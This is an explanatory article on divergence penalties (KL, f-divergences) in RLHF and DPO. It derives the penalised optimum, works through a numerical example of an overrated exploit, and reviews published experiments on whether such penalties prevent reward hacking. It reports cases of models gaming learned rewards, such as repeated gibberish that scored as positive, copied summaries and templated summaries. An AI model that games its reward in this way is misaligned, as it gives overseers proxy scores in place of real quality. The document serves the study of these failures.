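# Divergence penalties in preference optimisation and whether they prevent reward hacking

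## Learned rewards, reference models and the penalty for moving away

A divergence penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that lowers the model's score as the model moves away from its starting version. Developers apply it during preference training, when a model that already writes fluent text learns which of its possible answers people prefer. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as one probability distribution departs from another. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations used KL as of 2026.

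The penalty exists because preference training relies on an imperfect score. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers usually train a second model to predict human judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that this second model rates highly. Where the predictions are wrong, a bad answer can earn a high score. The penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, which should give it fewer chances to find such answers. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives, and much of the disagreement is about a short piece of mathematics.

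The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The reference model is a fixed model, usually a copy of the policy made just before preference training begins, and the penalty measures the policy's distance from it. The true reward is how good a response really is, and the proxy reward is the imperfect score that training increases instead.

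### From comparisons to a score

People are poor at scoring texts on an absolute scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) first asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10. They gave this up because two good labellers would use the scale differently, and because scores drifted over a training run as labellers got used to the model's changing output. Asking which of several texts is better avoids most of these problems, so the standard record is a preference pair. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write it as a prompt x, a preferred response and a dispreferred one.

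To turn pairs into a score, developers assume that every response has a hidden reward and that people choose between responses with odds set by the difference in reward. This is the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

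where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The model thus expects labellers to disagree, which they do. In the summarisation project of Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers who compared the same summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, dispreferred)) over the data, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves this loss unchanged, because it depends only on differences in reward.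 The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers fix it by convention.

The loss constrains the score only on responses that resemble the data, and the data cover very little. Ziegler and colleagues trained one of their reward models on 5,000 comparisons of continuations 24 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, more than 10¹¹² such continuations are possible. Most are nonsense that no labeller will ever see, but the reward model scores them all. Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 comparisons and still described their data as small and as coming from a narrow range of summaries. If the policy starts to write texts unlike those the labellers judged, the scores become extrapolations.

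Reward models also make errors where data are plentiful. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. On edits that shortened the summary, their larger reward model did so 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human judges, so it was biased towards length. The labels themselves can also be at fault, in which case even a reward model that predicts them perfectly is still a proxy. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning alone became what the team called "smart copiers". On news articles, 98% of the sentences in their summaries were copied whole from the source, yet labellers chose these summaries over human-written ones 84% of the time. The team suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

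### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward, or that lower it. Over-optimisation is how this appears in measurements taken during training, where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots these trends in detail and treats over-optimisation as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

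The early examples are easy to recognise. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward and no divergence penalty. The model continued every passage with the same incoherent string, which began with an exclamation mark and repeated the words "These" and "easily". The classifier rated this text 99.97% likely to be positive. In the summarisation project, a policy was pushed very far from its reference model. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about landlords, flatmates and girlfriends followed the same template, including the misspellings, and most ended with a plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the summaries still conveyed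 the rough gist.

Some reward hacking produces readable text. Lambert's examples of training gone "off the rails" include repeated text and sudden changes of language, but also mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow and that reaches badly wrong answers. The difference matters for the penalty because a string like "easily easily easily" is extremely improbable under any sensible reference model, while a plausible but wrong proof is not.

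### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The first term is the expected proxy reward. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's probability of it. KL is the average log density ratio over the policy's own responses, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models are identical. Because the average is over the policy's own responses, the penalty falls mainly on responses that the policy gives often and the reference model would rarely give. This version is called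 reverse KL, and "KL" without qualification refers to it here. Swapping the two models gives a different quantity, forward KL. Beta is the weight on the penalty, and a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

A program samples a response, looks up the log-probability of each token under both models, and subtracts beta times the difference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score is usually given once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. Values of beta are not always comparable between papers. For instance, *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also multiplies the reward by 1 − beta, so its beta of 0.5 corresponds to a beta of 1 in the formula above.

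This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes three steps. First write out both terms as one sum over all responses and take −beta outside:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Next, since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), move it into the fraction. The denominator becomes π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). These products do not sum to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

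$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Finally, rewrite the objective in terms of π*:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. Lambert and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on agents, give the same proof.

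The optimum is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/beta), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with equal proxy reward keep their relative odds from the reference model, and a response that the reference model could never produce still has zero probability. If two responses differ in proxy reward, their relative odds change by a factor of exp(difference/beta), which grows very fast as beta shrinks. For a difference of 1, the factor is 2.7 when beta is 1 and about 22,000 when beta is 0.1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, because only the ratio of reward to beta matters.

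The formula is best read as describing the policy that training moves towards, since training does not reach the optimum exactly. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training episodes, their policy's reward was well below the best available at a given KL. More training closed most of the gap.

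### Where the penalty came from

Penalising a model for moving away from a reference is an older idea than reward models for text. In KL control, a branch of control theory, an agent maximises a task reward but is penalised for diverging from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied this to small neural networks that composed melodies or wrote out molecules as strings. The method trained a network on data, froze a copy of it, and then used reinforcement learning to reward the network, in the musical case for following rules of music theory. Training on data alone had produced tunes that wandered, but hand-written rules often could not be "fully trusted", so the frozen copy served as a second source of guidance.

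Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and replaced the rule-based reward with a learned one. For summarisation they set beta at 0.1 or 0.03. For the style tasks they adjusted it during training to keep the KL divergence at a chosen value, 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. A year later Stiennon and colleagues used the same penalty on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters.

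By then the penalty served two purposes. The first was to keep the text fluent and varied. Labellers in the style tasks judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. The second was to keep the policy to responses that the reward model could score reliably. Stiennon and colleagues described this as stopping the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model had seen in training. Rafailov and colleagues gave the same two reasons in 2023.

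The penalty keeps the model's responses fluent and varied, and separately limits how much the model exploits errors in the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the first job would be necessary even if the reward were flawless, because without a penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. The paper interprets the closed-form optimum as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/beta) as the evidence. This explains well why penalised models stay fluent, but gives less reason to expect the penalty to prevent reward hacking. Errors in the reward are errors in the evidence, and the paper acknowledges that language models can exploit the errors of reward models.

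The KL penalty has two parts: a bonus for entropy, meaning spread-out probabilities, and a penalty for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. The entropy bonus is not enough to keep text fluent. When Ziegler and colleagues tried it alone on the sentiment task, the model produced more varied gibberish with the same high score, so fluency depended on the part tied to the reference model.

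An accident in the same project showed more clearly that the reward and the KL penalty do different jobs. A programming error flipped the signs of both, and the combined effect was that training still kept the model close to natural language but now favoured the texts that labellers liked least. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and overnight the model learned to write only that, in fluent prose, even when the opening was innocent. This was an extreme case, because a reversed reward is wrong everywhere, including close to the reference model, but it shows that readable output is not evidence of a sound reward.

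### A worked example

An example with three possible responses shows how the second job can fail. Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer with probability 0.90, a good answer with probability 0.09, and an exploit with probability 0.01. The exploit is a bad answer that the reward model overrates. The true rewards of the three responses are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model assigns them 0, 1 and 2.

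At beta 1, the closed-form optimum multiplies the three probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e², which gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, 1.219, gives the policy in the second row of the table. The other rows follow in the same way.

| Policy | Plain | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0 |
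| Optimum at beta 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Optimum at beta 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Optimum at beta 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 | −0.70 | 3.7 |

At beta 1, training helps. The exploit's probability has grown by a larger factor than the good answer's, but it started at a ninth of the good answer's probability and is still lower. As beta falls, the exploit overtakes the good answer, and at 0.25 the policy chooses it 84% of the time. True reward peaks at 0.144, near beta 0.82, and below about 0.53 the trained policy is worse than the model it started from. The proxy reward, the only one of the two that a developer can measure during training, keeps rising as beta falls.

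If the reward model had scored the exploit correctly, at −1, a low beta would have been the right choice. The optimum at beta 0.25 would earn a true reward of 0.85, compared with 0.21 at beta 1. A heavy penalty therefore suppresses the good answer as well as the bad one. It delays the failure but does not remove the cause, which is that the reward model gives a score of 2 to a response worth −1. Gao and colleagues interpreted their own experiments similarly. They found that a KL penalty affected true quality in much the same way as stopping training early, though they cautioned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

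Whether a KL penalty is safe depends on how improbable the overrated responses are under the reference model and on how badly the reward model overrates them. The numbers in the example are invented. If the reference model gave the exploit with probability one in a billion, the exploit would overtake the good answer only below a beta of about 0.055, and at 0.25 it would hardly ever appear. If the exploit instead scored 5 rather than 2, it would take 56% of the probability even at beta 1.

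### Three views of the penalty

One view is that KL is adequate because, with a sensible beta and a reward model that is accurate near the reference model, the penalty keeps training within the region where the scores can be trusted. A second view is that a penalty is the right approach but KL is too weak, because it counts a density ratio only by its logarithm. At beta 0.25, for example, the policy gives the exploit 84 times as often as the reference model does, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 4.4. On this view, the solution is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average under the reference model of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1. A third view is that no penalty on distance from the reference model is enough, because reward hacking depends on how wrong the scores of a policy's responses are, and distance measures only how unusual those responses are.

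## How direct preference methods build the penalty into the loss

Training against a separate reward model is laborious because the policy has to generate responses throughout the run, the reward model has to score them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm has to turn the scores into updates. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that the closed-form optimum makes these steps avoidable. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on preference pairs with a loss much like the one used to train a reward model. It works offline, learning from a fixed set of labelled responses without sampling from the policy during training. The KL penalty enters through the way the loss combines beta and the reference model's probabilities, so the code has no separate penalty term.

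### Deriving DPO

The closed-form optimum turns a reward into a policy. DPO runs the same equation backwards and turns a policy into a reward. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is beta times the log density ratio. The second depends on the prompt but not on the response. It is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and even estimating that sum takes a lot of computation.

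The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Write y_w for the preferred response in a pair and y_l for the dispreferred one. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

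What remains is a formula for human choices that contains only the two models and beta. The last step is to put the policy being trained, π_θ, in place of π* and choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

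The example with three responses illustrates the inversion. At beta 1, the log density ratios of the plain answer, the good answer and the exploit are −0.20, 0.80 and 1.80. Adding log Z, which is 0.20, to each ratio recovers the proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

Every policy therefore implies a reward equal to beta times its log density ratio, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model takes this form for some policy, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so DPO loses no generality by using the implicit reward.

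Each gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response y_w and lowers that of the dispreferred response y_l, scaled by beta and by σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). This sigmoid weight starts at one half, because the policy equals the reference model and both implicit rewards are zero. It shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly, and approaches one if the policy ranks the pair badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the language model degenerate.

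DPO does not train a separate reward model, but it still optimises a proxy reward, which the preference labels define directly. If labellers tend to choose an overrated answer, the loss favours that answer, just as a reward model trained on the same labels would. Beta has the same meaning as in the penalised objective. For example, if labellers prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, the loss is lowest when the two log density ratios differ by 1/beta, as they do at the optimum of that objective.

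### Replacing the logarithm

The logarithm in DPO comes from the choice of KL as the penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, worked out which other penalties can be built into the loss in the same way. They were concerned about diversity, because reverse KL tolerates a policy that keeps only a few of the reference model's answers. They cited evidence that models fine-tuned this way give less varied text and express a narrower range of political views.

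They started from the family of f-divergences. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, write u for the density ratio, and average f(u) under the reference model:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

Setting f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence. A different f changes the optimum, even though the rest of the training objective stays the same.

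To find it, consider moving a tiny amount of probability onto a response y. Per unit moved, the expected reward changes by r(x,y) and the penalty by β f′(u), where f′ is the derivative of f. At the best policy, no transfer of probability between two responses can improve the objective. So r(x,y) − β f′(u) must have the same value for every response that the policy can produce. Call that value λ(x). Then

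$$r(x,y)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\lambda(x).$$

Formally, λ(x) is the Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. There is one such requirement for each prompt, and it covers all responses to that prompt together, so λ(x) is the same for both members of a preference pair. It cancels in the Bradley-Terry model as β log Z(x) did. The resulting loss, which Wang and colleagues call f-DPO, is the DPO loss with f′ in place of the logarithm:

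$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)-\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

The table gives the functions for the divergences that Wang and colleagues tried. Forward KL is reverse KL with the two models swapped. Jensen-Shannon compares each model with the average of the two. The alpha-divergences range from reverse KL, as α approaches 0, to forward KL, as α approaches 1. The last column gives the density ratio at the optimum, found by solving the equation above.

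| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | Density ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | exp((r − λ)/β − 1) |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | β/(λ − r) |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 1/(2 exp((λ − r)/β) − 1) |
| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | (u¹⁻ᵅ − (1 − α)u − α)/(α(α − 1)) | (1 − u⁻ᵅ)/α | (1 − α(r − λ)/β)^(−1/α) |

In each row, λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. For reverse KL, λ factors out of the exponential as 1/Z(x), but for the other divergences it stays inside the formula. The main text of Wang and colleagues also gives a shorter expression with a normalising constant in front, which is exact only for reverse KL; their proof uses the multiplier λ.

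The derivation's equation need not hold for a response to which the best policy gives zero probability. Such a response could have any reward below the level at which including it would improve the objective, so the reward cannot be recovered from the policy. Wang and colleagues rule out this case by requiring that f′ be invertible and undefined at a density ratio of zero. For the four divergences in the table, f′ falls to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero. Taking away the last of a response's probability would therefore increase the penalty by more than any finite reward could offset, so the best policy gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce.

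Chi-squared fails this test. Its f is (u − 1)² and its f′ is 2(u − 1), which equals −2 at zero, so the best policy can give a low-scoring response zero probability. Chi-PO, a version of DPO based on chi-squared, avoids the problem by adding a KL term to the penalty. Total variation, another common measure of distance, fails for a different reason. Its f′ takes only two values, one for ratios above 1 and one for ratios below, so it is the same for a slightly favoured response as for a greatly favoured one.

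Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found that if f is smooth enough and f′ has a limit at zero, the substitution works exactly when that limit is minus infinity. The substitution does not require f to be convex or f′ to be invertible.

The same behaviour at zero makes the link between the loss and the penalty weaker than the derivation suggests. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that if the policy drives the probability of a dispreferred response to zero while the preferred response keeps some fixed probability, the loss on that pair reaches its minimum whatever the reference model is. Pipano and colleagues add that an objective that penalises only the responses in the dataset leads to the identical f-DPO loss, so the loss can also be derived from a much weaker penalty.

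### The price of concentrating on one response

β f′(u) is the marginal penalty for moving more probability onto a response whose density ratio is already u. Reward hacking of the kind in the worked example concentrates probability on a response that the reference model rarely gives, so the penalty's behaviour at large ratios matters most. Adding a constant to f′ changes neither the optimum nor the loss, so the useful comparison is how far f′(u) rises above f′(1), its value where the trained and reference models agree.

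| Divergence | Rise at ratio 2 | At 10 | At 100 | At 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 | log 2 (0.69) |
| Forward KL | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 | none |
| Chi-squared | 2 | 18 | 198 | 1,998 | none |

For reverse KL, the marginal penalty grows as the logarithm of the ratio, so each tenfold increase in the ratio adds 2.3. For chi-squared, it grows in proportion to the ratio. For the other three, it levels off, at 1/α for the alpha-divergences. The five are scaled slightly differently, and doubling beta for Jensen-Shannon and halving it for chi-squared would make them agree for small departures from the reference model. This would not change the pattern at large ratios.

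The formulas imply that the divergences proposed for diversity resist concentration on a single response less than KL does, although this is not an experimental result. These divergences are meant to keep text varied, and they do so by discouraging the model from abandoning responses that the reference model gives often. Forward KL penalises this very heavily, because near zero its f′ falls as −1/u, much faster than the logarithm. But it only weakly penalises taking up a response that the reference model almost never gives.

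The choice of divergence makes a large difference in the worked example. At beta 1, the optimal policy gives the exploit 6% of the probability under reverse KL, 22% under the alpha-divergence with α = 0.5, 47% under forward KL and 81% under Jensen-Shannon. Doubling beta to put Jensen-Shannon on the same scale lowers its figure to 37%. Tuning beta separately for each divergence does not remove the difference. The highest true reward at any beta is 0.144 under reverse KL, about 0.11 under Jensen-Shannon and about 0.10 under forward KL, compared with 0.08 for the reference model.

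When the marginal penalty is bounded, a low probability under the reference model also no longer protects against an exploit. If the reference model gave the exploit with probability one in a billion, the optimal policy at beta 1 would still give it about 45% of the time under forward KL, and almost never under reverse KL. At the optimum, reward minus marginal penalty must be equal for all answers. The exploit's reward is 2 higher than the plain answer's, but its marginal penalty can rise by no more than 1, so the policy must take probability from the other answers until their marginal penalties fall enough to make up the difference. In this example, a low reference probability starts to protect against the exploit again only when beta is above about 1.8.

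These figures show what each penalty would permit at the exact optimum, but they give little indication of how fast a policy would get there. A real training run is unlikely to sample a response that rare, and an offline method learns about it only if the data contains it or something similar.

### What the f-DPO experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested their losses on IMDB film reviews and on HH, Anthropic's dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the film reviews, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive text and used a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. They compared f-DPO, at a beta of 0.1, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this work, which they ran at four penalty weights from 0.01 to 0.3.

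f-DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same divergence from the reference model, even though PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. PPO also became unstable when the penalty subtracted from the reward was forward KL or Jensen-Shannon, because these penalties vary much more from one response to the next than reverse KL does. Reverse KL produced the least varied text and forward KL the most, with Jensen-Shannon in between.

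For the conversations, they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. They measured alignment with the preference data as an accuracy, and variety with several measures, including entropy, which is higher when responses are more varied. Two years later, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, retrained the same model with several of these losses and asked GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The two teams calculated entropy on different scales, so entropy values can be compared only within a column.

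| Penalty | Accuracy, Wang and colleagues | Entropy, Wang and colleagues | Win rate, Kim and colleagues | Entropy, Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | – | 33.5% | 3.51 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 52.0% | 2.72 |
| Alpha (0.3 for Wang, 0.1 for Kim) | 59.8% | 12.85 | 47.5% | 3.13 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 34.5% | 3.35 |

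Both teams found that a model trained with forward KL keeps its text varied but learns little from the preferences. In the later experiment, its answers beat the dataset's preferred answers barely more often than the untrained reference model's did. Wang and colleagues found a small advantage in variety for Jensen-Shannon, but in the later experiment its entropy was slightly lower than DPO's. Its win rate was 3.5 points higher, but Kim and colleagues judged each model on only 100 prompts, so the gap could easily be chance. In the earlier study, reverse KL had higher accuracy than Jensen-Shannon but lost to it when GPT-4 judged the answers on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. Winata and colleagues describe the original experiments as small-scale.

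Wang and colleagues also studied calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. They proved that the divergence limits how much training can worsen calibration error, and found that a larger beta kept the error lower in practice. For KL, the limit is 2√(2·KL), which reaches 1, the largest error possible, at 0.125 nats. The proof therefore gives no assurance at the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues let their policies move.

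None of these experiments tested for reward hacking, which would require a measure of quality separate from the reward. The film review experiment used the sentiment classifier as the ground truth, so a policy that exploited errors in the classifier would have counted as a success. One of Ziegler and colleagues' policies had exploited errors in theirs. In the HH experiments, the teams measured preference accuracy, variety and judged quality after training. The work that introduced bounded penalties therefore did not test the prediction that they leave more room for overrated responses.

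### Divergence from a target policy

Preference training also uses divergences for a different purpose, to measure how far the trained policy is from its target. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses an f-divergence this way and keeps the KL penalty, so its target is the ordinary closed-form optimum of the KL objective. With a perfectly flexible model and perfect training, every choice of f leads to the same policy. Real models miss the target, and f determines whether they cover all of its answers loosely or a few of them closely.

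One objection to DPO is that its substitution is sound only if the policy is already optimal, which it is not early in training. This is partly right. The algebra holds throughout training because any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Until training converges, however, that reward is not the one the preference labels support.

The full method needs several responses to each prompt and a reward model to score them. For ordinary preference pairs Han and colleagues use a shortcut. Let Δ be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, so that σ(Δ) is the policy's predicted probability of the recorded choice. They assign the recorded choice a probability of 1 − ε, with ε small, and measure the divergence between the two pairs of probabilities:

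$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-PO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(\Delta)}{1-\varepsilon}\right)+\varepsilon\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(-\Delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)\right].$$

Setting f(u) = −log u and letting ε go to zero gives −log σ(Δ), which is the DPO loss. Han and colleagues call this choice of f reverse KL. Kim and colleagues call it forward KL, as we do here, because the average is over the target, not the policy. DPO thus approaches its target in the sense of forward KL, but that target is the optimum under a reverse KL penalty.

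Kim and colleagues used Jeffrey's divergence (the sum of the two KL directions) to show that the loss for pairs generally has a different optimum from the full method, so the guarantee that every f leads to the same policy no longer applies.

On HH with Pythia 2.8B, Han and colleagues' best variant, an alpha-divergence with α = 0.1, beat the starting model's answers 80.5% of the time as judged by GPT-4, against 58.0% for DPO. But the DPO figure came from an earlier paper. When Kim and colleagues trained both methods from the same starting model with the same settings, the gap shrank to 4 points, with 75.5% for the alpha variant and 71.5% for DPO. The alpha variant's entropy was lower, 2.30 compared with 2.80 for DPO. For their tests on larger models, Han and colleagues switched to a form of the loss that drops the reference model and compares the policy's length-averaged log-probabilities.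 This version scored slightly higher than the best competing method on most measures, but those results are not evidence about a penalty for distance from a reference.

### Matching ratios

Kim and colleagues wanted a family of losses that would keep DPO's optimum without needing a reward model. Their starting point is another way to write that optimum, as the relative odds of two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\times\left(\frac{P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

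The odds under the best policy equal the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/beta, multiplied by the reference model's odds. This expression contains neither a reward nor Z(x).

These ratios determine the policy completely, so a loss that matches them for every pair will find it. The method, Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), rearranges the formula into a ratio that depends only on the labels, the odds against the recorded choice, and a matching ratio R that depends only on the two models:

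$$R=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

BPO uses a Bregman divergence to measure the mismatch between R and the ratio that the labels imply. It takes a convex function h, draws the tangent to its curve at R, and measures the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent at the labels' ratio. The labellers' exact odds for a given pair are unknown, but Kim and colleagues proved that an average over recorded choices gives the same loss up to a constant. One choice of h gives log(1 + R), which is the DPO loss. Any other strictly convex and smooth h has the same optimum, provided that the model is flexible enough and the data cover every pair. BPO therefore differs from f-DPO, where each f has its own optimum, and from methods such as IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one.

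The choice of h does change the weight that training gives to each example. The version that Kim and colleagues recommend has a setting that shifts weight towards pairs the policy already ranks with confidence. This setting is also called λ but is unrelated to the multiplier above. Very small values of R sometimes produced very large gradients, which the team prevented by treating any R below 0.01 as 0.01.

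On HH, this version beat the dataset's preferred answers 57.0% of the time, against 48.5% for DPO, and its entropy rose from 2.80 to 3.01. Its win rate on summaries of Reddit posts was 61.0%, against 47.0% for DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with a form of the loss that has no reference model, reached a length-corrected score of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, against 53.7% for SimPO, the method it extended. The gains on HH and on summaries come from 100 test prompts each and, like the results of the earlier studies, concern judged quality and variety. In theory, BPO should not change reward hacking at the optimum, because it has the same optimal policy as DPO, so an answer overrated in the labels ends up with the same odds under both.

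## The case that a KL penalty is adequate protection

People who consider a KL penalty adequate accept that the reward model is wrong in places, but claim that a policy kept close to the reference model seldom reaches those places. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes good practice as moving the policy far enough to improve its behaviour but not so far that the reward model becomes unreliable. Parts of the claim have proofs, which show how close the policy must stay to the reference model.

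### The reference model as a prior

In the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues, the reference model is a prior and the reward is evidence. To derive it, first subtract a constant from the reward so that its highest value is zero, which leaves the optimum unchanged. Then imagine a test that a response y passes with probability exp(r(x,y)/β). By Bayes' rule, the distribution of responses that pass is

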